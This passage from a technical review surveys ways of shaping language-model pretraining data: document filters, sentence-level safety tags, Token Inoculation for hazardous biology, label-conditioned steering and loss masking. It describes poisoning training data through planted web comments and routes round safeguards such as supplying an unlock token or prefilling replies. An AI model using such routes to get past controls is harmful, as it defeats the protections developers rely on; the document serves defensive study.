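The ratio rule for profane words in the German corpus removes far less than C4's 7.6%. In one web snapshot, Gold and colleagues had 3,683,040 documents left when they reached this step, and the rule removed 33,421 of them, or 0.9%. Not all of the difference comes from the ratio, because an earlier step had used a list of adult and other unwanted sites to remove pages, and the language and word list were different. A low removal rate can also mean poor recall, which these counts can't measure.

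A classifier with a very low threshold still drops harmless documents. Among the documents that both the word list and the classifier rejected, O'Brien and colleagues found an article on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. They accept that their false-positive rate is probably high. The word list alone dropped 8.42% of the web documents, whereas the list followed by the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 dropped 0.94%. If the classifier is roughly right at that threshold, about eight in nine of the documents the list dropped were clean.

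In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of text that dropping whole documents might miss, which is text an outsider plants in the comments under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a sample of about 182,000. They simulated such planting by replacing real comments in saved copies of the pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the copies through the steps that builders of an open corpus use.

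| Step | Share surviving the step | Share surviving so far |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from the page | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and web address | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 3.9% |

Since only 3.4% of pages had comments, about 0.13% of all pages could carry a planted comment into the training data. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same corpus.

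These were quality filters, not propaganda filters, so the figures aren't a miss rate for a concept filter. They do show that a short passage has little effect on whether a page is kept. The three filters after extraction kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with real ones, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect of the planted text. A concept filter that averaged its scores over a long page would have the same weakness. The maximum rule would do better, but only if the classifier recognised the comment as harmful. In Graf and colleagues' training experiments, the planted text only favoured one company over a rival, which looks like an ordinary opinion.

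### When removing documents changes nothing

Even a filter that finds the right documents may not change the model's behaviour. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Rosser and Lee report that removing carefully chosen training examples did little better than removing random ones. They started with OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on about 25,000 example conversations to make it behave like an assistant. They then picked seven of the fine-tuned model's habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

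For each habit, they ranked the 25,000 documents by how much each seemed to contribute to it. Their ranking methods ranged from asking another language model to estimating each document's influence from the gradients of the loss. They removed the top 10% or 25%, trained again, and compared the result with removing the same number of documents at random. When they removed 10%, only refusal clearly fell by more than it did with random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% ranked highest for that habit did not make the model use such phrases less often.

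A ranking method did work in another experiment by Rosser and Lee. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made it give badly misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 documents at random lowered this to 13.9%. Removing the 6,000 that a language model ranked highest, 97% of which were risky advice, lowered it to zero.

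A better explanation is that the assistant habits didn't come from the documents being filtered. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, most of the habits still appeared, though refusal did not. They suspect the model had already learned these habits in an earlier training stage that included assistant-like text, and that almost any fine-tuning made them appear. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version of the model that had skipped that stage.

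This weakens the experiment as an objection to filtering pretraining data, which aims to remove a subject before the model learns it. The rankings also measured estimated influence, not whether a document expressed a concept, so a poor result from them is not evidence that concept labels fail. The language model doing the ranking was told to ignore the topic and look for indirect effects.

The objection is still partly right. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the fine-tuning data, which amounts to having a perfect label for that habit. The model used bold in as many answers as before. Habits of style and attitude may be too widespread, or too easily brought out by other text, for any filter to remove.

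O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, which depends on precise facts in a few documents, from tendencies such as toxicity, which don't. They tested two small models from another group, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. With no attack, the filtered model never complied with harmful requests. But when the prompt included examples of compliance, it scored 0.85 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1, while the unfiltered model scored 0.67. On this evidence, document filtering is much more promising for removing facts than for changing tendencies.

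### The case for whole documents

Document labels take little work to produce, and sometimes they already exist. Experts had sorted 24,453 papers into hazardous biology and 66,360 into general biology before O'Brien and colleagues began, and nobody had to mark the passages that made a paper hazardous. Running the filter also takes little compute, because the word list left the classifier only about 35 million of the web corpus's 410 million documents to process. Labelling every token would have required 500 billion decisions, although a screen could reduce that number too.

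A document label can also cover meaning that no smaller unit contains, as in the one-sided ferry report or the three sentences that together reveal the vet's address. This works only if the classifier reads the whole document at once. A pipeline that scores short segments and uses the highest score to decide whether to drop the document will miss whatever a segment filter would miss.

Document filtering leaves the surviving documents unchanged, with no placeholders and no tokens excluded from the loss, so the developer can train on them without changing the training code. It also keeps the dropped text out of the model's context, where loss masking would leave it. These advantages and its simplicity make document filtering a natural baseline for finer methods, and Rathi and Radford compare their token filter against it.

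## Tagging sentences and segments

A document filter must keep or drop a whole page, even when only two of its sentences are harmful. Conditional pretraining keeps every page and tags each part of the text by what it contains. The model learns from all of the text, and the developer later uses the tags to steer the model's output.

### From a score to a tag

The developer splits each document into sentences and scores each sentence with a classifier. Depending on whether the score is above or below a threshold, the developer inserts one of two control tokens, the good tag or the bad tag, directly before the sentence. The model then trains on the whole sequence by next-token prediction. To generate text, the developer starts the model off with a good tag and sets the probability of the bad tag to zero.

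A simpler version has a single tag for harmful sentences and leaves the others untagged. The developer then generates text without the tag.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use a short formula to explain why a tag gives control. If f is the kind of text that comes next, an ordinary model has to infer f from the context:

p(next word | context) = Σ_f p(next word | context, f) · p(f | context).

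Suppose a rude prompt makes toxic text 80% likely to follow, and a certain insult has a probability of 10% in toxic text and 0.1% elsewhere. An ordinary model gives the insult a probability of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 8%. A model that relies entirely on a tag marking the text as good gives it 0.1%, because the rude prompt no longer affects the probability that the text is toxic. Real models don't follow their tags so completely, and a strong enough prompt can still make toxic text more likely.

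### What labelling errors cost

Tagging removes no text, so it wastes no clean text in the sense used so far. Labelling errors still do damage, but of a different kind. Suppose a corpus has a million sentences, 1% of them toxic, and the labeller finds 90% of the toxic sentences and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| Tag | Toxic sentences | Clean sentences | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
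| Good | 1,000 | 980,100 | 0.10% |

More than half of the sentences under the bad tag are clean. A filter would have removed them, but a model trained with tags still learns their vocabulary and facts. The only thing it learns wrongly is to associate such sentences with the bad tag.

The 1,000 toxic sentences that the labeller missed are a bigger problem. They carry the good tag, so the model learns them as examples of good text. If only toxic text is tagged, they carry no tag, and the model learns them as part of its default behaviour. In both cases, the developer can't exclude them later, because the model will be used under the same condition, with the good tag or with no tag.

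If h is the toxic share of the corpus, r the share of toxic sentences that the labeller finds, and f now the share of clean sentences that it wrongly flags, the toxic share under the good tag is

(1 − r)h / [(1 − r)h + (1 − f)(1 − h)],

which is close to (1 − r)h when toxic text is rare and false flags are few. If the labeller found only half of the toxic sentences, the share would rise from 0.10% to 0.51%. If it instead flagged 10% of the clean sentences by mistake, the share would barely change, at 0.11%. A developer who tags can therefore set a much stricter threshold than one who filters.

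That holds only if the false flags are random. If a tagger had the same bias as C4's word list, text in African American English would stay in the training data, but the model would learn not to write in that dialect when given the good tag.

Tags also lengthen the training text, by 5% with one tag for every 20 tokens and by less than 1% with one for every 128.

### Toxic sentences, personal details and untidy code

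Developers had used tags before, mostly to state a document's source or type. Korbak and colleagues based theirs on how acceptable the text was, and found that tags worked substantially better before each sentence or line than before each document. This is probably because a tag on a long document describes most of its sentences poorly. If the ferry article had a single tag marking it as bad, the model would learn to expect departure times and views of the cliffs after that tag.

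They trained models of 124 million parameters, a small size even then, on 3.32 billion tokens each. There were three tasks:

| Task | Unit | Labeller | Condition for the good tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | Sentence | Toxicity classifier | Toxicity probability of 0.00056 or less |
| Avoid personal details | Sentence | Pattern rules and a name detector | No detail found |
| Follow Python's style guide | Line of code | Style checker | No violation found |

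The toxicity classifier had been trained on short online comments, so the team gave it single sentences to score. In the other two tasks, one detected name or one misplaced space was enough to tag the whole unit as bad. This rule wrongly tags a smaller amount of clean text when the unit is a sentence than when it is a long document, and all the flagged text is kept.

The toxicity threshold is extremely strict. The paper defines the score as the negative of the toxicity probability but lists a positive threshold, which makes sense only as a limit on the probability itself. On that reading, a sentence with a toxicity probability of just 0.1% would still get the bad tag.

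Korbak and colleagues compared tagging with ordinary training and with document filtering, in which they dropped documents with poor average scores and repeated the rest until the model had seen the same number of tokens. They sampled 4,096 short texts from each model and scored them with the tools that had labelled the training data. The average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with tags, about a thirteenth as much.

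Filtering had the best or second-best score on every task, and it beat tagging on code style. But on personal details and code style, it reduced general ability more than any other method tested, measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Tagging was the only method that no other method beat on both task score and general ability in any of the three tasks. Tagged models were also slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but filtering did better than tagging on a test of writing working programs.

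The team tried several thresholds for each method and picked the one with the best combination of score and general ability. A stricter threshold for tagging gives fewer sentences the good tag, while a stricter filter discards more documents and repeats the remaining ones more often. In all three tasks, the team chose a stricter threshold for tagging than for filtering. This is what one would expect if a false flag does less harm under tagging, but the comparison is loose because the tags depend on single units and the filter on document averages.

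They also had another language model write prompts over ten rounds to provoke bad output from the models. The most effective prompts produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. On personal details, the tagged model held up better on average, but the worst prompt against it, a list of email addresses, scored 0.058, while the worst against the ordinary model scored 0.036. On code style, the worst prompts scored 0.71 against the tagged model and 0.41 against the ordinary one. A tag can evidently lower the average rate of bad output while leaving some prompts that are still very effective at provoking it.

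The model did better when it had the tags from the start of training, with a personal-details score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when the tags were introduced halfway through.

The main weakness of these results is that the same tools labelled the training text and scored the output. If the toxicity classifier can't recognise a certain kind of abuse, sentences of that kind got the good tag in training and would also get a low toxicity score in the test. The thirteenfold drop is therefore weak evidence about harmful text that the classifier missed.

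### Marking sentences in hazardous biology

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) applies the single-tag version to hazardous biology. Its method, Token Inoculation, trains a finished chat model in two stages. The first continues pretraining on text in which a special token precedes each hazardous sentence. The second fine-tunes the model on questions about the same subject, teaching it to answer correctly when the token precedes the answer and to refuse the same questions when the token is absent. The public service then runs without the token.

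To score the sentences, they built what they call a hazard axis. They used one keyword list for laboratory methods and another for clinical medicine and epidemiology to collect 1,000 sentences of each kind. A small model turned each sentence into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. If μ_lab and μ_clin are the average embeddings of the two groups, the axis is

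a = (μ_lab − μ_clin) / ‖μ_lab − μ_clin‖,

and a sentence's hazard score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and a. The score runs from −1 to 1, and sentences above 0.15 got the token. Within a sample of 5,000 papers from the hazardous collection that the *Deep Ignorance* team also used, this marked 40.5% of the sentences.

This labeller needs no hand-marked examples and very little compute, but it measures how much a sentence sounds like laboratory work, which is only loosely related to danger. In a paper on inherited immune disorders, it marked 7 of 18 sentences, including one that only lists the types of immune cell that keep a common virus under control.

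On Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the results were:

| Model | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Other subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training without the token | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, which edits weights to remove knowledge | 22.9% | 72.7% |

The MMLU column averages biology, virology and non-scientific subjects. The 17.9% score is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The model still has the biology knowledge, since it answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly in a separate test where the service supplied the token.

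Ordinary refusal training made the model refuse far too many questions, including harmless ones about biology. Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it must withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the tagged training questions from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge under the token were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This is moderate support for an argument against filtering, at least for developers who want a model that can tell dangerous questions from safe ones.

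The refusals are still far from precise. When the questions had no answer options, the model refused 87.9% of the hazardous ones but also 30.1% of those on virology. The abstract gives an accuracy of around 18% on hazardous questions, which fits only two of the five models; the other three scored between 22.1% and 30.2%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 17.4%, but its MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 49.8%.

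### How widely to mark

Lee and colleagues then varied the threshold to find out how much of the hazardous corpus the token should cover. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of the share of its original hazardous accuracy that it lost and the share of its original virology accuracy that it kept. At a threshold of 0.15, these shares were about 77% and 90%, for a score of 0.831.

Marking nothing in the first stage gave 0.701. Fine-tuning with the token therefore produces much of the effect on its own, and the sentence tags add to it. In a related comparison, a model without sentence tags still answered 36.9% of the hazardous questions correctly, about twice as many as a model with them.

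The score fell when the token covered either less or more than 40.5% of the sentences. At a threshold of 0.25, which marks 25%, hazardous accuracy rose because much of the dangerous material was unmarked. At −0.10, which marks 86%, virology accuracy fell because the token then stood for biology in general, so the refusals spread to harmless questions. When tagging has low precision, the model keeps the wrongly marked knowledge but becomes less willing to use it.

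The best threshold also depended on the fine-tuning questions. The 0.15 threshold matched the minimum hazard score of the multiple-choice questions used in the second stage. With open-ended answers, the best threshold was 0.05, which marked about 64.5% of the sentences. In that experiment, 99.9% of the questions scored at least 0.05. A developer should probably tag the pretraining text at about the same level of hazard as the questions the model must refuse. This evidence comes from one model and two question formats, and the open-ended results changed fairly little with the threshold.

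Experts had already classed every paper in the tested corpus as hazardous, and the rest of the corpus was unmarked Wikipedia text. In a web crawl, where hazardous biology is rare, the same threshold could mark many harmless laboratory sentences. Lee and colleagues also introduced the tags to models that had already learned the biology, so their results don't show what would happen if the tags were present from the start of pretraining.

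### Who controls the token

Token Inoculation works only if the provider controls the token and keeps the weights private. As with other tags, anyone who holds the weights could use the token to get the hazardous answers. Lee and colleagues exclude such an attacker from their threat model and say an open release would need other defences that act on the weights.

In training, the token stood at the start of the answer, where only the service can write if the model is closed. Typing the token into the question instead doesn't unlock the answers. Qwen2.5-14B refused 88.8% of the hazardous questions when a user did this, slightly more than the 86.3% it refused without the token. The refusal rate rises to 97.3% if the service's tokenizer doesn't recognise the token and splits it into ordinary characters. Llama 3.1-8B refused nearly everything once the token appeared in the question, including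 99.2% of questions on non-scientific subjects, so typing the token can make a model useless for that request.

Some services let users write the first words of the model's reply. These services would have to remove the token from that text, because users could otherwise put it where it unlocks the answers.

### Longer segments with more labels

A pair of good and bad tags commits the developer to one definition of harm. If the definition changes, the developer must relabel the corpus and retrain the model. Castillo and colleagues designed MANCELLE-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, to avoid this by giving each segment of text many labels.

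Their labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to a fairly specific pattern in the text. They started with 65,536 features, discarded those that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, and grouped the rest by meaning. This left 844 conditioning units, each with a plain-language description. A developer can steer the model towards a new concept without retraining by expressing the concept as a combination of these units.

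The segments are 128 tokens long under the labelling model's tokenizer, or about 256 under MANCELLE-3B's, which splits text more finely. Castillo and colleagues chose this length because shorter segments would have made pretraining slower and used more memory, so their choice isn't evidence that 128 tokens is the best length for control.

A unit counts as active if any of its features responds to any token in the segment. To keep this rule from marking too many units as active, the team removed features active in more than half of the segments and selected units so that no more than 100 would be active at once.

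At this length, the whole ferry article fits in one segment, so a single tag would be no more precise than a document label. If segments can have several tags, this one can be tagged with travel, scenery and medicine. Longer units lose less information this way, although the tags still don't show which sentences are about which subject.

A separate part of the network, the encoder, processes the labels, which don't appear in the text. The part that writes the text can read the encoder's output but can't change it, so a user's prompt can't directly overwrite the label. The team also spliced together pieces of different documents during training, which made the preceding text less useful for prediction and the labels more useful.

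When nobody sets the labels, the model predicts the next segment's labels from the text so far and then follows them. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still influence the labels indirectly by choosing text that shifts these predictions, though they expect this to require access to the model's weights.

To test control, the team steered models towards a range of concepts and then attacked them with text designed to remove the concept from the reply. Under an automated search for such text, MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its steering strength. Two models with far more training, steered by an ordinary instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%. An older model of similar size, which the team had fine-tuned to follow steering instructions, kept 85%. When the attacker could use the weights to optimise the input directly, that older model kept well under half of its strength,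 while MANCELLE-3B kept at least 81%. Attacks that wrote into the network's internal activity weakened MANCELLE-3B about as much as the other models.

These tests measured whether a chosen concept stayed in the reply. Keeping a harmful subject out may be harder, since the model must avoid every way of expressing it.

Computing the labels also took 5–10% of the compute budget, and the share was that low only because the model read the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass of the same length would take about half as much compute as pretraining. They blame the repetition for the model's slightly lower scores on general benchmarks, such as 35.0% on MMLU compared with 38.6% for the older model. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, consider that scoring text with a small classifier takes little compute compared with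 pretraining.

### Tags for whole documents

Document tags can require no labelling work when the information already exists. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. Ordinary training on 160 billion tokens gave 55.7%.

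Website names seem to help by grouping documents, regardless of what the names mean. When Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random string, the score stayed at 56.7%. With very coarse tags that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", the score was 56.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so these small differences are uncertain.

The tags also gave some control over toxicity. When the team prompted the model with Wikipedia's address, it produced less toxic text than without a tag, and the effect was stronger than in a model trained without tags. This is a blunt way to reduce toxicity, since the tag leads the model to write like an encyclopedia. A website's name can't separate an abusive comment from the polite article above it, and a developer who wants friendly conversation has no suitable tag to use.

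*Safety Pretraining*, by Maini and colleagues (2025), tags text directly for harmfulness. According to Castillo and colleagues, it combines these tags with filtering, rephrased versions of harmful text, and data that encourages refusals. A harmfulness tag is closer to the developer's aim than a web address is, but someone has to label the text first. Because the method uses four measures together, a good overall result wouldn't show how much the tags contributed.

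With both kinds of document tag, one tag has to describe many different sentences, a drawback that Korbak and colleagues found. These tags work best for properties that run through a whole document, such as its source, general quality or one-sidedness. A sentence tagger would miss the bias in the one-sided ferry report, and the model would learn that bias as its default.

A model trained only on tagged text can also come to depend on the tags. Gao and colleagues trained one model with a website's name on every document, and its average score fell to 50.3% when they tested it without one. The untagged 10% at the end of training prevented this. Korbak and colleagues similarly left the tag off a random 1% of sentences, which slightly improved general ability and had a negligible effect on how often the model wrote bad text.

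Whatever the model reads without tags becomes part of its default behaviour, and the end of training strongly influences that behaviour. A developer who wants the benefit of leaving the last 10% untagged should therefore first filter harmful sentences out of that portion, so that they appear only in the tagged part.

### How precisely to place a tag

The results on how widely to mark suggest that a tag's boundaries matter, but they don't suggest that every boundary must be exact. Selective inoculation is a more direct test of placement, though it is done in fine-tuning and uses whole examples as the unit. An inoculation prompt is an instruction to behave badly, placed before a training example so that the model connects the bad behaviour with the instruction and doesn't adopt it in general. Selective inoculation adds this prompt only to examples that contain the bad behaviour.

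In one such test, every training example for a seven-billion-parameter model had a desirable trait, and half also had an undesirable one. Prompting only the half with both traits suppressed the undesirable trait about as well as prompting every example. It also preserved more of the desirable trait when that trait was writing in capitals, but made little difference when the trait was citing sources. Each setting had only one training run, so this is only weak evidence that tagging too widely can suppress good features along with bad ones. It is consistent with the loss of virology when Lee and colleagues marked too many sentences.

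Sentence tagging in pretraining involves millions of tags, so random mistakes have more chance to average out than in fine-tuning. But the sentences around a tagged one are about the same subject and often share its vocabulary, whereas fine-tuning examples are usually separate conversations. The model may therefore have more trouble learning where the tagged behaviour ends.

Tagging the right examples also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will appear only with the tag. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien and colleagues put an invented token in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) of every fine-tuning example that contained risky advice. Without the token, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions of the same kind, down from 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no preparatory training on the token's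 meaning. But putting the ordinary words "in quarantine mode" in the system prompt, without the token, raised the rate to 51%.

More text about the token didn't reliably help either. In a separate series of runs, the rate was 26% with 300 million tokens of the synthetic documents and 38% with 1.8 billion. This may be because each document both described bad behaviour and confined it to the token, and the model learned the description more readily than the restriction.

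Lee and colleagues cite Riché and Warncke, who found that prompts with no relevant meaning can reproduce a substantial share of the benefit of inoculation. In those cases, the model has learned only that bad behaviour goes with a fixed pattern in the text, and rewording the prompt usually weakens the protection. Developers who use tags should therefore test the model with prompts that resemble the tagged text but lack the tag, because testing on ordinary prompts alone could miss this failure.

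### Whether the model should predict its own tags

The tag is a token, so the developer must decide whether to train the model to predict it. Korbak and colleagues did, which taught the model to forecast whether the next sentence would be good or bad. The model also learned to write tags, including bad ones, so they had to block the bad tag when generating text.

The alternative is to mask the tag's loss, so that the tag stays in the model's input but the model isn't trained to predict it. Gao and colleagues chose this after finding in preliminary experiments that training on the website names slightly lowered benchmark scores. Training on a single good or bad tag could lower scores less. A web address is several tokens long and often hard to guess, so predicting it may take up more of the model's capacity.

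Lee and colleagues also mask the token's loss in both stages of training, so that the model never learns to write the token that unlocks its hazardous answers. They don't compare this with unmasked training, but the reasoning is strong, because a model that could write the token in its own reply might unlock those answers without the user supplying it.

MANCELLE-3B is an exception because it has to predict its own labels when the developer doesn't set them. Castillo and colleagues therefore train it to predict the next segment's labels through a separate output, whose loss has a tenth of the weight of the main loss. If a service always sets the tag or always leaves it out, the model doesn't need to predict it, and the developer can mask the tag's loss.

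## Excluding tokens from the loss

A model trained with tags still learns to write the harmful text. Loss masking and token removal both keep the model from being trained to predict the flagged tokens, and removal also takes them out of its input.

### A five-token example

As before, mᵢ is 1 for each flagged token and 0 for every other token. The masked objective is

L = Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) · ℓᵢ, with ℓᵢ = −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

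Suppose the text is "take a tablet before boarding" and the labeller flags only "tablet", so that m₃ = 1. With some invented but plausible losses, the five predictions look like this:

| Word to predict | Model reads (masking) | Loss | Model reads (removal) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | earlier text | 4.6 | earlier text | 4.6 |
| a | take | 1.4 | take | 1.4 |
| tablet | take a | not counted | take a | not counted |
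| before | take a tablet | 2.3 | take a ▢ | 2.5 |
| boarding | take a tablet before | 3.0 | take a ▢ before | 3.2 |

If the loss on "tablet" is 3.9, masking the word reduces the total loss from 15.2 to 11.3. Masking removes only the third prediction from the loss. The fourth and fifth still depend on "tablet", so the model still learns to use the word to predict what follows. Wang and colleagues point out that training shapes a masked word's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at that position, only to help predict unmasked words. The model can therefore learn a good deal about "tablet" without being trained to produce it.

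Removal also skips the third prediction, but the model now sees a placeholder when it makes the fourth and fifth. Those two predictions teach it nothing about tablets, and they are slightly harder because a useful word is missing, which brings the total to 11.7.

The same mask can cover whole sentences if mᵢ is 1 for every token in them. This changes what the model learns from the masked text, because it also removes the predictions that depend most on the harmful words. In the ferry article, masking both medical sentences leaves "The upper deck" as the next text to predict, and the mention of a tablet helps little with that prediction. If the labeller flags only "seasick" and "tablet", the model is still trained to predict "an hour before boarding" with those words in its context, so it learns when to take the tablet. Masking only keywords may therefore leave most of the advice in the training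 signal.

### How masking makes a word less likely

Masking lowers the probability of a word even though no term in the loss penalises it. Suppose word x follows context c with frequency P(x | c), and the labeller flags a share m(x) of those occurrences. The average masked loss after that context is

−Σₓ P(x | c) · (1 − m(x)) · log p(x | c),

and the probabilities that minimise it are

p(x | c) = P(x | c)(1 − m(x)) / Σ_w P(w | c)(1 − m(w)).

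For example, suppose "you can take a" precedes "taxi" half of the time, "tablet" 30% of the time and "seat" 20% of the time. If the labeller flags every "tablet", an ideal model gives "taxi" a probability of 71%, "seat" 29% and "tablet" zero. If the labeller misses one "tablet" in ten, the model gives "tablet" about 4%.

The formula fails where the labeller flags every continuation, as in the middle of a masked sentence, because the denominator is zero. The model's predictions there depend entirely on what it learned from other text. A model might therefore seldom begin a harmful passage but still be fairly good at continuing one that a user has started. A developer should test for this by prompting the model with the first halves of harmful passages.

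Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, ran a similar test on private details. They put the same invented signature, with a postal address and phone number, into 100 business emails and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on them for three passes. They gave the model a sign-off and the sender's name and sampled 100 continuations. All 100 contained the full signature after ordinary training, and none did when the signature's loss was masked.

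A result of 0 in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. This was also an easy case for masking, because the model had no other text to learn the signature from. A model that isn't trained to predict a paragraph of medical advice can still learn much of it from unflagged text on the same subject.

### What removal costs

Replacing flagged words with a placeholder and masking its loss keeps every other word in its original position. Deleting the words would be simpler, but the model would then train on text like "take a before boarding" and learn to write broken sentences.

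Removing tokens leaves gaps in the remaining text. If the labeller removes "seasick" but not "until it passes", the model has to predict "until it passes" without knowing what is passing. Wang and colleagues object to removing spans because it corrupts the document, and the damage grows with the share of the text removed. Losing two sentences hardly affects the ferry article, but a first-aid manual could lose so much that the rest makes little sense. Rathi and Radford trained models with masking and with removal to measure the trade-off between them.

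Removal can also make the labeller's misses more harmful. Suppose a document states a dose twice and the labeller catches only the first mention. Under masking, the model can predict the second mention by copying the first, so it has little need to memorise the dose. Removal replaces the first mention with a placeholder, so memorising the dose may be the only way to predict the second.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) compared almost exactly these two arrangements in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned models on records containing made-up secret codes. The models trained to predict replies that always contained the code. In some runs the code also appeared in the input, whose loss was masked, and in others the input had a blank in its place. Models that could copy the code from the input barely memorised it, even after extensive repetition. When the code was blanked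 out of the input, models could learn to recall it reliably.

They studied fine-tuning and made no claims about pretraining, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the stage of training. A developer who removes a specific detail should therefore search the rest of the document for other copies of it.

### Errors in one role at a time

A token normally serves as both a prediction target and context. To separate these roles, Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in web text with wrong words. In their target-only condition, the model read the clean text but had to predict the wrong words. In the context-only condition, it read the wrong words but had to predict the original text. They measured damage as the increase in loss on clean text relative to a model trained on clean text.

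They tried random wrong words from anywhere in the vocabulary and predictable ones that a small language model picked to fit the preceding text. A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 17.4 on the random words, 6.6 on the predictable ones and 4.0 on the original words.

When the errors served as both targets and context, random and predictable words did similar damage. When they served as only one, random words did more damage as targets and predictable words did more damage as context. The result held for GPT-2, several sizes of SmolLM2 (a family of small open models), and models that were already pretrained.

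A further experiment suggests why. Yuan and colleagues varied how well the wrong word fitted the text before it and the text after it. If the word also fitted what came after, a better fit with the preceding text slightly reduced its damage as context. Otherwise, a better fit increased the damage, presumably because a model learns to ignore an obvious error but relies on a plausible one.

Replacing a removed token with a harmless word would probably do more damage than using a placeholder that can't be mistaken for a word. If a developer replaced "tablet" with "biscuit" to keep the sentence readable, the model would learn false connections between biscuits and seasickness.

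### Masking or flagging known errors

Yuan and colleagues used the predictable errors to compare masking the loss at known error positions with flagging the same positions in the input. The flag is a learned vector added to the representation of each wrong word, so that the model can use it when predicting later tokens. At test time, every token gets the flag for reliable text.

The share of the damage that an action repairs is

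(V_noisy − V_action) / (V_noisy − V_clean),

where V is each model's loss on clean held-out text. A negative share means that the action made the model worse.

| Action | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the loss on the wrong words | −13% | −0.3% |
| Flag the wrong words in the input | 39% | 41% |

The flag lowered GPT-2's loss on 97% of the held-out passages, while the mask lowered it on only 17%. Flagging randomly chosen positions gave −1%, so the benefit came from the correct labels, not the extra vector.

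Masking failed because predictable errors do harm mainly as context, and masking leaves the context unchanged. It also removes about a tenth of the training targets without replacing them, which may explain why GPT-2 got slightly worse.

This is weak evidence about harmful text. The wrong words did damage by misleading the model about what followed, whereas harmful passages are usually coherent and fit the text around them. General loss is also the wrong measure of whether a model can write abuse or explain a dangerous procedure, because a model with an excellent general loss could do both.

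The need to act on the right role does carry over. Loss masking leaves harmful text in the context, however accurate the labeller is, so a developer worried about what the model learns by reading that text has to change the context itself.

### Selecting tokens to improve training

Developers used loss masks for other purposes before applying them to harmful text. Kosireddy and Lucas report that the developers of Llama 2, an open chat model, masked the user's questions during fine-tuning so that the model learned to answer questions without learning to write them. In 2024, Hans and colleagues masked randomly chosen tokens, which sharply reduced word-for-word memorisation and left general performance nearly intact.

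Also in 2024, Lin and colleagues used selective loss in *Rho-1* to make training more efficient. They scored each token by its excess loss, which is its loss under the model in training minus its loss under a reference model. If "harbour" has a loss of 5 under the first and 2 under the second, its excess loss is 3, and the model can still improve on it. A random string of characters might have a loss of 12 under both models, so its excess loss would be zero and training on it would be a waste.

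This score needs no concept labels, but it measures only how well a model predicts the token. Yuan and colleagues showed that such a score misses how the token, as context, affects what the model learns to predict next. In their experiments, predictable errors had much lower losses than random ones but damaged the model's predictions of later text more. They also cite Ye and colleagues, who studied reasoning problems with deliberate mistakes and found that masking the mistaken steps was unnecessary once the input marked them as mistakes.

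For the same reason, excess loss can't replace a concept label. A reference model may predict a clear paragraph of hazardous biology well when the model in training doesn't yet, and the score would then favour training on it.

### Learning to recognise abuse without learning to write it

Masking leaves the context intact, which is an advantage for a developer building a content moderator. To test this on toxic text, Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, from shortly before the end of its pretraining. They trained it on the last 4 billion tokens of its original data, mixed with about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed the original corpus's toxicity filter.

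They labelled each Reddit sentence as not toxic, possibly toxic or definitely toxic. The models differed only in how they used these sentences:

| Model | Reddit tokens it practised | Other Reddit tokens | Perplexity on clean Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 18.78 |
| Clean sentences only | 97 million | none | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | 212 million | none | 17.41 |
| Loss masking | 97 million | 115 million, read only | 17.14 |
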